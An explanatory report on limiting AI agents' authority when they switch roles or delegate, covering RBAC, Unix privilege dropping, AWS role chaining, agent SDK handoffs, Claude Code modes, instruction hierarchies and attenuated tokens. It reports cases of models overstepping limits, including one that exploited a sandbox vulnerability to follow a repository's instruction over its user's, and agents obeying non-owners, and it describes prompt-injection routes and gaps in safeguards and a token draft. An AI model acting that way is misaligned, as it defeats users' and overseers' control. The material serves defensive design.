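| Conversation history | The collector came across next year's budget while looking for the ledger. The sender can't open the budget but can quote it in the message. |
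| Long-term memory | The agent saved a note about salaries while working for Alice. When a junior colleague uses it next week, it can repeat the note. |
| Queued actions | The sender schedules the message for 18:00, and the agent becomes the collector again to correct a figure. The collector can't send mail, but whatever it puts in the draft goes out at 18:00. |

Revoking the old token fixes the problem in the first row and perhaps the one in the second. It doesn't remove text the agent has already read. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a cached result can remain available after the right to read its source ends. Revoking the token also doesn't cancel the scheduled message, because the mail server already has it.

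### Activating one role at a time

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to users. In the model that Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues published in 1996, a user starts a session and activates only some of the roles available to her. If R(s) is the set of active roles in session s, and P(r) is the set of permissions of role r, the session has the permissions

perms(s) = ⋃ P(r), for all r in R(s).

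The company can therefore make both roles available to the report agent's account and activate only the collector role at the start. If the agent then follows an instruction in an invoice to mail the ledger, the mail server rejects the request. This protection disappears if the model can activate roles itself, because the invoice could also include an instruction to activate the sender role first.

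Dynamic separation of duty forbids conflicting roles in the same session. The standard that Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues proposed in 2001 expresses the rule as a set of roles C and a number n, which is at least 2. Every session must satisfy

|R(s) ∩ C| < n.

With C = {collector, sender} and n = 2, the agent has to drop the collector role before it can become the sender. In the proposal's example, a cashier who is also allowed to act as a cashier supervisor must drop the cashier role before switching, which means closing the cash drawer.

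The cashier can switch roles safely because the cashier closes the drawer first, but an agent has no equivalent step. It can read the ledger, drop the collector role, activate the sender role and mail the figures it read, all without violating the formula. The formula also covers only the roles active in a single session, so two copies of the agent could each hold one role and pass the text between them.

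The same weakness affects reviews. An agent could write the report, drop the writer role, become the reviewer and approve its own work. Under a stricter rule, the company would record who worked on each item and prevent anyone who wrote a report from approving it in any later session. The company would also have to decide whether a second copy of the same model counts as someone else.

### What the agent has read

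Brewer and Nash proposed a rule based on history in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). They were concerned with consultants and analysts who advise competing companies. Their model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may start with any company, but each choice restricts the later ones:

- The consultant may read a file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already read, or if they have read nothing from that company's conflict class.
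- The consultant may write to a company's files only if the reading rule permits access and they can't read unsanitized information about any other company. Sanitized information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes.

Suppose two rival software suppliers, A and B, have sent confidential bids to Alice's company, and the report agent reads A's. It may no longer read B's bid, but it may still read files about the company's bank, which competes with neither supplier. The writing rule prevents the agent from copying A's prices into the bank's files, where another agent working on B's bid could read them.

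Under a similar rule, the report agent would lose permission to write to anyone outside finance once it had read a finance file, whatever role it took on next. Zhou and Zhang describe *Bounded Agents* as a current system of this kind, since it keeps a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The history has to be kept with the text as well as the session, so that if the collector saves a summary to long-term memory and a new session reads it, the new session inherits the restriction.

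However, the rules quickly become too strict. An agent that has read unsanitized files about both supplier A and the bank may not write to either company's files. A quarterly report draws on many sources, so someone would have to decide what counts as sanitized. Having the model summarize the files is not a reliable way to sanitize them, because an injected instruction can influence the summary too.

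### Dropping privileges in Unix

For decades, Unix programs have changed their authority mid-task. A mail program might start with the rights of the administrator, called root, and later switch to those of an ordinary user. The system keeps three user IDs for each process. The effective ID determines most of what the process may do, the real ID normally shows who started it, and the saved ID holds an identity the process may return to.

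A program drops its privileges temporarily if it changes the effective ID and leaves root in the saved ID. Anyone who then takes control of the program can restore root. To drop privileges permanently, the program has to remove root from the real, effective and saved IDs.

In *Setuid Demystified* (2002), Chen, Wagner and Dean showed how easily programmers confused dropping privileges temporarily with dropping them permanently. They built and compared models of the relevant system calls in Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. The same call, `setuid`, could do either, depending on the system and on the process's current IDs. Some manual pages were wrong or incomplete. In one version of the mail program Sendmail, a call meant to give up a privileged group permanently left that group in the saved ID, so an attacker who took over the program could have regained it. The paper proposed separate functions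 for dropping privileges temporarily, dropping them permanently and restoring them.

The report agent drops its privileges only temporarily if its program keeps the collector's token for later. That may be reasonable when the agent must switch back and forth, but the developer should choose it knowingly. A simple test is to try to read a finance file after the switch and confirm that the file store denies access.

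Even permanently dropping privileges leaves some access in place. Unix checks permissions when a process opens a file, so a process that opened a file as root can still read it after becoming an ordinary user. Programmers deal with this by having the program close such files before it drops privileges. An agent would have to close its connections and remove from the conversation what it read under its earlier role.

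### Assuming a role on AWS

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program changes its authority by assuming a role, which is an object with permissions attached. Each role also has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. If the company ran the report agent there, the switch could work as follows:

1. An administrator creates two roles, ReportReader and ReportSender, each with its own permissions and trust policy.
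2. The agent's program asks to assume ReportReader and gives "alice" as the source identity, a label for the person behind the work.
3. AWS checks the trust policy and returns temporary credentials. They last an hour by default and at most 12 hours, depending on the role's settings.
4. The program can include a session policy with its request. The session then has only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, so the policy can narrow access to this quarter's folder but can't add anything. It must also permit the later switch to ReportSender.
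5. When the figures are ready, the program uses ReportReader's credentials to assume ReportSender. AWS calls this role chaining.
6. AWS returns new credentials that carry ReportSender's permissions and not ReportReader's. The source identity is still "alice".

The trust policy for ReportSender might contain this rule:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ReportReader" },
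  "Action": [ "sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity" ],
  "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceIdentity": "alice" } }
}
```

Only a session that already has the role ReportReader and the label "alice" can use this rule to become the sender. ReportReader's own permissions must also allow both actions.

A chained session can last at most an hour. If the program requests more time, AWS rejects the request instead of shortening the session. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the limit doesn't apply when a user's own credentials start the first session.

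The source identity can't change during a session, and it persists through every later role in the chain. A request to set a different value fails, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. This is useful as long as the agent works for Alice. If the chief financial officer starts asking it questions in the same chain, those requests will also appear in the logs under Alice's identity, so the program has to start a new chain for each user.

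AWS doesn't check that the label is true. If the agent's program chooses the label and no policy restricts it, a compromised program can enter somebody else's name. The company running the agent therefore has to control where the label comes from, for example by having its login system supply it.

Role chaining also leaves two gaps. First, the ReportReader credentials stay valid after the program assumes the ReportSender role, so the program has both sets until the older one expires. Second, a later role need not have fewer permissions than an earlier one. The session policy from step 4 applies only to the ReportReader session, so if an administrator gives ReportSender broad permissions, the agent gains all of them at the switch unless the program sends another session policy.

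### Handoffs in OpenAI's Agents SDK

AWS enforces its switch outside the agent. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the model decides when to switch. The toolkit presents each possible handoff as a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. Each handoff has a fixed destination, and developers can disable a handoff while the agent is running. Microsoft's framework also lets agents choose when to hand off, while the developer decides which handoffs are possible.

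Developers who don't want the receiving agent to get the whole conversation can use a ready-made filter that removes all tool calls from the history. If Alice's conversation moves from the report agent to an HR agent, the filter would remove the report agent's requests for the ledger. But if the report agent had already told Alice that revenue fell by 4%, that figure would remain because it is in an ordinary reply.

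Version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's openai-agents package packed the earlier conversation into a single message by default, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again, according to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. The option, which OpenAI now describes as a beta feature, produces a summary in the assistant's name. This can make it harder to tell what Alice asked for from what the agent found in a file. Zhou and Zhang warn that summaries can obscure which source supports a statement and what someone approved. They suggest linking each statement to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

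Automatic checks may not carry over after a handoff either. In this toolkit, input guardrails, which examine incoming requests, apply only to the first agent. A guardrail on the HR agent that rejects questions about other people's salaries wouldn't run if Alice reached that agent through a handoff. Output guardrails apply only to the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI recommends separate guardrails on the tools when each call needs a check.

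Credentials can also remain in the run's context object, where OpenAI tells developers to keep existing application state. The object stays available after a handoff because the handoff remains within the same run. If the object contains Alice's token for the finance files, any of the HR agent's tools that use the object can use the token too, even if the developer has filtered every message.

Starting the next turn doesn't necessarily clear the history. OpenAI lists four ways to carry a conversation forward. In two of them, OpenAI's servers store the earlier turns, and the application sends only an identifier and the new message. In those two cases, deleting the application's own copy doesn't change what the next role receives, so the developer has to stop using the identifier to keep the earlier turns from carrying over.

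### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Coding agents often have one mode for planning and another for making changes. In Codex, the user switches to a read-only mode to plan without making changes, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code, approving a plan also switches the mode.

Suppose a developer at Alice's company asks Claude Code to fix the script that totals the ledger. In plan mode, which normally blocks edits to the source, Claude Code explores the files and writes a plan. The developer can then approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and confirm each edit by hand, or ask for more planning. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the developer.

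Approving the plan also changes the permission mode for the whole session, including for work outside the plan. Anthropic explains that auto mode allows most file edits in the working directory without sending them to the classifier. If the plan mentions only the ledger script and the developer chooses auto mode, Claude Code can therefore edit the payment script in the same directory without another approval.

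Zhou and Zhang propose to separate these decisions. The user first authorizes limited exploration, which may need less access than carrying out the task. The agent then looks for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) all fall within the existing grant G:

A(π) ⊆ G

If no adequate plan fits within the agent's current permissions, the agent can request the missing permission separately. The developer would then approve an edit to one script, and the mode wouldn't give the agent access to the rest of the directory. This requires software that can reliably work out which permissions a plan needs, which is difficult when the plan is a page of prose.

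Claude Code also keeps the planning conversation by default, and offers to clear it at approval only if a setting is turned on. A malicious instruction in a file the agent read during planning can therefore still influence the model once it can make edits. Claude Code doesn't send tool results to the classifier, so text in a file can't manipulate the classifier directly, but the classifier also doesn't review the ordinary edits that auto mode allows.

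Claude Code handles other parts of the switch more carefully. When the user enters auto mode, it suspends broad rules such as permission to run any shell command, and it restores them when the user leaves. If the user changes mode while the classifier is reviewing an action, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode wouldn't have requested, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic also says that a subagent started during planning stays in plan mode even if its own settings would let it edit files. The agent therefore can't avoid the restriction by delegating.

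The model also can't change the mode when someone asks it to in the conversation. An agent that can run commands might try to change it by sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal pane, but the classifier blocks such attempts by default.

The protection is much weaker in an interactive terminal session that the user started with the option to bypass permissions. Claude Code still tells the model to plan without editing, but if the model tries to edit anyway, the edit goes ahead without asking the user for permission. The agent appears to have given up the power to edit but can still use it, like a Unix program that keeps root as its saved user ID.

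### Starting the new role with a fresh context

The surest way to remove text left over from an earlier role is to start each role with an empty conversation. The sender's conversation would then contain nothing about next year's budget, and an instruction hidden in an invoice would carry over only if someone copied it.

A fresh context doesn't by itself reduce an agent's authority; the program also has to change the agent's credential and tools. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, a beta for its current models, each subagent has its own context, but OpenAI notes that every agent can use all the tools in the request.

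Starting with an empty conversation also loses useful information. The collector may have found that one office reports its sales a month late, and an agent that doesn't know this could explain the figures wrongly. A summary can preserve such findings, but it may leave out the details that matter for security, depending partly on which model writes it. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the weaker model's reports often left them out.

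Restrictions can be lost along with permissions. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation. Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation, and clearing the conversation at a role change could also remove it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold, because the program stores deny rules separately from the conversation.

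OpenAI recommends starting with one agent and splitting the work only when the next part needs different instructions, tools or policies, because splitting early creates more prompts and more places where someone must give approval. This is sensible for the quality of the work, but a change from collecting to sending meets the condition for splitting, because the tools and policy both differ.

How much context an agent should carry over depends mostly on who may see the information. A planner and an executor that both work for Alice on the same files can usually share a conversation, and the executor benefits from what the planner learned. The main risk is an injected instruction, so if the planner has read untrusted material, it is worth losing that benefit to give the executor a fresh context. When the agent moves from Alice to a colleague with less access, it should always start with a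 fresh context and fresh long-term memory.

The sender needs only the finished report, the address and any restrictions that Alice set. Ordinary software can pass these on from stored fields, so no model has to summarize the conversation. An instruction hidden in the report would still reach a sender that runs on a model. For a single message to a fixed address, the company could avoid this by having an ordinary program send the file.

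## How models are trained to tell whose instructions count

A file store can check a token before serving a file, but a language model has nothing comparable to check before following an instruction. The report agent's model receives the company's standing instructions, Alice's request, the invoices and the checking subagent's findings as one long text, and it has to work out which sentences are orders and who gave them. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to do this according to their published rules.

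### OpenAI's chain of command

The software around a model labels each message with its source, such as developer, user or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions largely by these labels:

1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can change them for a particular product.
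3. Developer instructions come from whoever built the application, here Alice's employer.
4. User instructions come from Alice.
5. Guidelines are OpenAI's defaults, and even a hint from the context can override them.
6. Tool outputs, attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

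The model should treat any instruction in the lowest category as information. However, someone with authority can delegate some of it to the text containing the instruction by saying so in ordinary, unquoted words. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer pastes in a customer's preferences, which ask for a thank-you line and free shipping, and tells the model to use them only for style. The model should add the thank-you line but refuse the free shipping, because the developer delegated authority only over style.

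Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI wants the model to consider how much the user probably knows about a file, so an instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder. Even if a user explicitly tells the agent to follow a page on the company wiki, it should ask before following an instruction there to switch off two-factor authentication, because someone may have tampered with the page.

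### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude), and users. They normally receive trust in that order, but He and colleagues point out that the hierarchy is explicitly not strict. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct Claude to work against users' basic interests.

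Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be either. Content from documents, search results, tool outputs, and agents or people who aren't principals counts only as information, even if it is phrased as an order.

An operator can also tell Claude which users have authority over which subjects. This helps when the chief financial officer joins Alice's conversation. In OpenAI's hierarchy, both are simply users, so a later instruction from the officer, or from a junior colleague, overrides Alice's unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

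For a team of agents, the two sets of rules work out as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | No authority unless someone delegates it | Information, not an order |
| Message from another agent | Depends on the label: no authority as a tool output, a user's authority as a user message | An order if that agent is a principal, otherwise information |
| Agent directing subagents | Needs explicit permission to start them and must keep them within its own scope | Acts as their operator or user |
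| Subagent receiving orders | Gives them the authority of the label they arrive under | Treats the directing agent as its operator or user |
| Approval quoted by an agent that can't give it | No authority | A report that someone approved, to be checked if the action is consequential |

The rules are stricter about what a subagent sends back than about the orders it receives. The attacks on coding agents by He and colleagues exploited this by delivering the attacker's text to the subagent as a user's message. OpenAI tells models to look for pasted text inside a user's message and to ask about anything suspicious in it, but a subagent can often ask only its parent, which has already accepted the text. Anthropic's rules don't remove the problem either, since the parent really is the subagent's principal.

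Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's revision adds a note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If the company bars the report agent from sending mail, the agent shouldn't start a subagent to send it.

### A request passed on by the checker

Suppose the checking subagent returns its findings with the sentence "Alice also wants the HR files attached". The sentence might be true, if Alice wrote to the checker directly. The checker might also have misunderstood something or copied the sentence from a malicious invoice. The report agent can't tell which happened from the sentence alone.

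Under OpenAI's rules, a subagent's reply that arrives as a tool output has no authority, even if it mentions Alice. Alice did ask for a report that somebody would check, so she presumably wants errors in the figures corrected, but that doesn't extend to new attachments. OpenAI tells its models to seek clarification when an instruction in a tool's output might be intended but could have serious side effects, and to get approval before going beyond the agreed scope. The agent should therefore ask Alice and leave the HR files out unless she agrees.

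According to Mowshowitz, the October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so Alice can now explicitly override it. If she had told the agent to send the report without asking again, it could have done so. It still couldn't have attached the HR files, because her waiver would have covered only the message she requested.

Under Anthropic's rules, the report agent is the checker's principal, not the other way round, so the checker's sentence is at most a report that Alice approved something. Claude should compare such a report with whatever else it knows before taking a harmful or irreversible action. Sending an email full of salaries is irreversible because nobody can reliably recall it. The report agent would find nothing about HR in Alice's own messages, so it would ask her. OpenAI's rule leads to the same outcome, but it starts from the kind of message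 that carried the sentence, while Anthropic's starts from who had the power to approve.

Both fit the 1993 calculus, in which a checker that quotes Alice hasn't proved that she said anything.

The agent's memory may complicate this. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revision adds a subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If the agent remembers that Alice attached a staffing file last quarter, the checker's claim becomes more plausible. But Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance as using context without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request, or revealing private information, so the agent should still ask.

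*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source with the right to direct a task may lack the right to amend, suspend or revoke it. The paper cites a case reported by OpenAI, in which a long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed an instruction in a public code repository to submit them there as a proposed change. After about an hour, it found a vulnerability in its sandbox and submitted the change. The repository's instruction may well have been ordinary guidance for contributors. If so, nobody attacked the model, and it gave a file's instruction priority over its user's.

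### How well models follow the rules

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy as a training method in 2024. Developers train a model on conversations with conflicting instructions so that it learns to follow the higher-priority instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists later variations, including training models to ignore instructions embedded in data and adding input signals that mark where each piece of text came from.

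*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states the task formally. If I is the set of instructions in the model's context and ℓᵢ is the level of instruction i, the active instructions are

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I has a higher level than ℓᵢ and conflicts with i}.

The paper also counts an instruction as a conflict when it goes beyond the scope that a higher-ranking principal authorized. An instruction to attach the HR files therefore conflicts with Alice's request, even though she never mentioned them. Applying this definition is the hardest part, because the model has to infer the scope from a sentence or two.

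A model can fail at three stages. It might miss the instruction in the checker's sentence, or notice the instruction but wrongly conclude that it is active. It might also correctly conclude that Alice has to approve, but attach the files without her approval. Clearer labels could help with the second failure but would do little about the third.

Many tests of whether a model can tell whose instructions count cover only part of the problem. *IH-Benchmark* notes that IHEval, an earlier benchmark, includes tool outputs but supplies the tool calls in advance, so the model never chooses an action that changes its environment. IHEval is therefore better at testing whether a model can tell which text takes priority than whether an agent will take a wrong action, such as sending the wrong file.

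*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the small number of levels. Its benchmark marks instructions with privilege numbers, and in a conflict the model should follow the one with the lower number. A company could use such numbers to rank the chief financial officer above Alice and Alice above a junior colleague. The software would have to assign the numbers and remove any that appear in an invoice, or an attacker could claim the top rank. Each conflict in the benchmark occurs within a single message, whereas the report agent's conflicts are spread over a long conversation.

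OpenAI has published compliance rates for the Model Spec as a whole:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures also cover things like tone, so an 87% score doesn't mean the model obeyed the wrong party 13% of the time. OpenAI reports that compliance with the chain of command improved too. All six models are now old, and OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test.

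Results on prompt injection depend even more on the test. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the commonly used robustness tests had become too easy to show further progress in the company's latest models. The company trained a model to attack its other models and find weaknesses to fix. A month later, He and colleagues published the subagent attack that succeeded in every attempt against GPT-5.5. A high score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack that enters the conversation by a new route.

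Requests can also come openly from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands. Some interactions were harmless and others were attacks. The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and were vulnerable to impersonation, among other failures. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures happen outside scripted tests but not how often. An agent like Alice's would face the same situation if a junior colleague wrote to it in a shared channel.

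Even agents that know whose instructions count may each leave a check to the other. In Alice's case, the checker might assume that the report agent will confirm the attachment with her, while the report agent assumes that the checker already has. The company could avoid this by making the report agent responsible for confirming every change to what it sends, though the agent would still need Alice's answer.

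### Whether the model's judgement should be the gate

Many security specialists conclude that a model should never decide whether an action may go ahead. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that instructions in a prompt influence a model's behaviour but don't enforce access, and that an attacker can use the same text to change how the model interprets the user's intent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* similarly suggests that a more deterministic component should hold the agent's keys.

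Celebi (2026), in *Can Is Not May*, tested this view with 54 scenarios, four models and 7,427 trials. When only a prompt set out what the models were allowed to do, unauthorized actions went through 18.3% of the time under social pressure, which is evidence against relying on prompts, at least for those four models. An external policy engine scores perfectly on the paper's measures "by construction". That score shows that the engine applies its policy correctly, but it would be the same if the policy were wrong. Celebi is affiliated with a company, Plaw, as well as a university, and Cloudflare sells security products, so both may have a commercial interest in external controls.

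OpenAI argues that models need judgement because instructions are never complete. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world. Suppose the report agent finds next year's budget among the finance files. Its token lets it read the budget, and it may send one message to the chief financial officer. No rule in the example stops it from attaching the budget, but Alice asked only for a quarterly report. The company could add a rule about budgets, but that rule wouldn't cover other unwanted attachments, while a model that understands the request can leave out all of them.

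Supporters of external controls can prove that the file store will refuse requests for the HR files regardless of the model's judgement, provided that the task grant excludes those files and every request goes through the check. They can't prove that the grant matches what Alice meant. Supporters of relying on the model's judgement can cite models that handle unforeseen cases sensibly and compliance rates that have risen since GPT-4o. This evidence can't establish an upper limit on how often an attacker will succeed, because the attacker can keep trying new wording.

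The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2025 Model Spec recommends recording an agent's agreed scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. OpenAI itself compares this with least privilege, the security principle of giving a program no more access than it needs. The 2026 revision, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

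It is safest to let the model's judgement narrow what the agent does but never widen it. The report agent may decline to attach a budget that its token allows it to read, and if an attacker talks it out of that decision, the token still limits the damage. If the agent decides that the chief financial officer needs the HR files, it has to ask Alice, and the file store won't serve them until her approval becomes a new grant. This slows open-ended work such as the disputed invoice, where Alice might have to approve several suppliers in one afternoon and could start approving them without reading the requests.

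## Passing less authority to subagents

If a model's judgement may narrow what an agent does but never widen it, the same should hold when the agent delegates. The report agent may pass the checking subagent all of its authority or only part of it, but never more. Let Aₙ be the authority granted at step n of a delegation chain, and tₙ the time when that grant expires. Every step then has to satisfy

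Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ and tₙ ≤ tₙ₋₁.

Security researchers call this narrowing "attenuation." Each grant includes only permissions from the grant before it, so no grant in the chain can exceed Alice's original one, however many agents take part.

The rule allows an agent to pass on all of its authority, because a set counts as a subset of itself. A report agent that hands the checker its whole token obeys the rule. The rule only stops authority from growing, so someone still has to choose a smaller grant.

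### Starting a subagent with selected references

Object-capability systems, where a program needs an unforgeable reference to every object it uses, apply the rule when one program creates another. The creator chooses which of its own references the new program starts with. If the report agent has references to the ledger, the budget and the mail server, it can start the checker with only the ledger. Nobody has to write a rule against opening the budget, because the checker can't open it without a reference.

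The report agent's reference to an object may allow more than the checker needs, such as writing as well as reading. In that case, the agent can create an intermediary that forwards read requests and rejects write requests, and give the checker a reference to the intermediary. The intermediary has to be ordinary code, since an injected instruction could cause a model to let a write through.

The checker can also receive references later, from any program that can reach it. Another agent could give it access to the payment system, which the report agent never had. The subset rule therefore limits each grant, not everything a subagent can do. Similarly, a read-only token from the report agent doesn't stop the checker from correcting the finance files if the checker's own account allows it. To keep the checker read-only, the company has to start it without access to that account, or the file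 store has to accept only the delegated token for this task.

### Macaroons and Biscuit tokens

With an ordinary access token, the report agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one. In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, described a token in *Macaroons* that any holder can narrow without contacting a server. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Without the key nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. For the checker, it works as follows:

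1. The file store picks a secret root key K and an identifier, and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
2. It adds a restriction, called a caveat, and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "finance files only"). The report agent receives the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The report agent adds a caveat of its own and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only"). It gives the checker the identifier, both caveats and s₂.
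4. The checker sends all of this with its request. The file store recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂, and checks the request against every caveat.

The checker can't remove "read only" because it would need s₁, which it never received and can't compute from s₂. It can add another caveat, because s₂ is the key for the next one. A weaker caveat has no effect, because every caveat must hold. When OAuth tokens use macaroons, the effective expiry is therefore the earliest one in the token, as Madden (2024) notes.

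A caveat can also require evidence from another service. The report agent could add a caveat requiring the company's login service to confirm that Alice is still logged in. The checker would fetch a short-lived confirmation, itself a macaroon, and send it along with the token. The file store can verify this confirmation without any relationship with the login service.

The main drawback of macaroons is that verifying one requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create a macaroon with no caveats. The file store can safely verify its own macaroons. But if the company wants a gateway run by another firm to verify the checker's requests first, it would have to give that firm the root key, which would also let the firm issue tokens for the file store.

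Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the token's first block with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The token also carries a temporary secret key. The holder uses it to sign one more block of restrictions, then replaces it with a new key for the next holder. Removing the last temporary key seals the token so that nobody can add more blocks, but whoever checks the token could still give a copy to someone else.

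*Crate biscuit_auth*, the Docs.rs documentation for Biscuit's Rust library, gives an example of a token that grants different rights to three files. Its holder appends a check that limits the token to reading the first file. The original rights remain in the token, but a request must also pass the new check.

Birgisson and colleagues chose the shared secret mainly for speed. On a server of the time, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and creating an RSA key pair took 54,000. They conceded that the only real advantages of macaroons over some older public-key systems were efficiency and ease of adoption. Efficiency now matters less. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, cites a Biscuit-based design for agents that verifies a token in about 49 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. Public keys are therefore usually the better choice for agents that work across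 several services, though macaroons still suit a single service that checks its own tokens.

Ease of adoption is harder to judge. In 2024, Madden listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Biscuit has a specification, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists implementations in several languages. But Biscuit's format differs from that of OAuth tokens, so a company that already uses OAuth would have to support both formats.

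### The Agent Delegation Chain draft

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes adding attenuation to OAuth's existing signed tokens. Each agent in the chain has its own token, and the checker presents the whole series to the file store, which can then verify every step without contacting an authorization server. In a token exchange, by contrast, the nested list of earlier actors only records who they were.

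A token in this design lists permitted operations and locations, and adds numerical or other limits. The draft defines five kinds:

| Limit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `max` | The value may not exceed a number | At most 5,000 rows |
| `one_of` | The value must be on a list | Only the third or fourth quarter |
| `not_one_of` | The value may not be on a list | Any file except the budget |
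| `prefix` | The value must begin with certain text | Only paths that begin with `/finance/` |
| `rank` | The value may not exceed a level in an ordered list | Data may go to other internal systems but not outside |

A child token has to repeat every limit in its parent, with the same or a stricter value. A token without a row limit would allow unlimited rows, so the file store rejects a child token that omits it. The file store also refuses any action that depends on a kind of limit it doesn't recognize.

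Suppose the report agent's token allows 5,000 rows until 10:30, and the checker asks for more:

| | Report agent's token | Checker's request | Checker's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | read | read and write | read |
| Rows | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Expiry | 10:30 | 11:00 | 10:30 |

The child token gets whatever the parent and the request both allow. For operations this is the intersection of two sets, and for rows and expiry it is the smaller of two values. The result can't exceed the parent's authority, whatever the checker requests. Its main contents would look like this, with the hash shortened:

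```
{
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "Xk3v...",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["https://files.company.example/finance"],
    "constraints": { "max_rows": { "max": 5000 } }
  }]
}
```

`del_depth` gives the token's position in the chain, starting from 0. `par_hash` contains a hash of the parent token, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the parent. When the checker asks for the ledger, the file store takes eight steps and refuses the request at the first failure:

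1. It verifies the signature on every token. The first token must verify under a root key that the file store already trusts.
2. It hashes the report agent's token and compares the result with `par_hash` in the checker's token.
3. It checks that the positions run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the chain is no longer than the first token permits. Asor suggests a low maximum, such as five.
4. It checks that each token's authority is a subset of its parent's.
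5. It checks that no token has expired and that no child expires later than its parent.
6. It checks that the checker holds the secret key to which its token is bound.
7. It looks up each token in a list of revoked tokens, which it may have downloaded earlier.
8. It compares the requested action with the limits in the checker's token.

Step 2 prevents one form of splicing, in which the checker presents its token with a broader parent from another chain. It doesn't stop a compromised report agent from delegating to the wrong agent.

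Step 1 in the first version of the draft has a serious gap because it specifies who must have signed the first token but not who must have signed the others. An attacker who copies the report agent's token from a log can't use it directly, because of step 6. But they could write a child token bound to their own key, compute the correct `par_hash` from the copy, and sign the child themselves. Steps 2 to 8 would all succeed. The file store must check that the child is signed with the parent's key or by a trusted issuer, and the draft should specify which.

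The depth check has a smaller flaw. A child may lower the maximum length of the chain, but step 3 uses only the maximum in the first token. If Alice's grant permits five tokens and the report agent lowers the limit to two so that the checker can't delegate further, the file store will still accept a third token.

A subset rule also isn't enough to limit quantities. The verification keeps no record of earlier requests, so the checker could ask for 5,000 rows three times and receive 15,000. The report agent could also start ten checkers with the same limit. Asor leaves any cap on the number of children to the system that issues the tokens. This matters more for money, since an agent allowed to spend €1,000 could give ten subagents a valid token for €1,000 each. Enforcing a total budget requires a shared counter, which the file store or payment service can keep only if it records what earlier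 tokens have used.

The proposal is an individual draft, dated 27 August 2026 and due to expire on 28 February 2027. Asor's company, Attenu, has a related product. The draft comes with a reference library, attenu-guard, which includes test chains that a correct implementation must accept or reject. The draft reports no trial with working agents.

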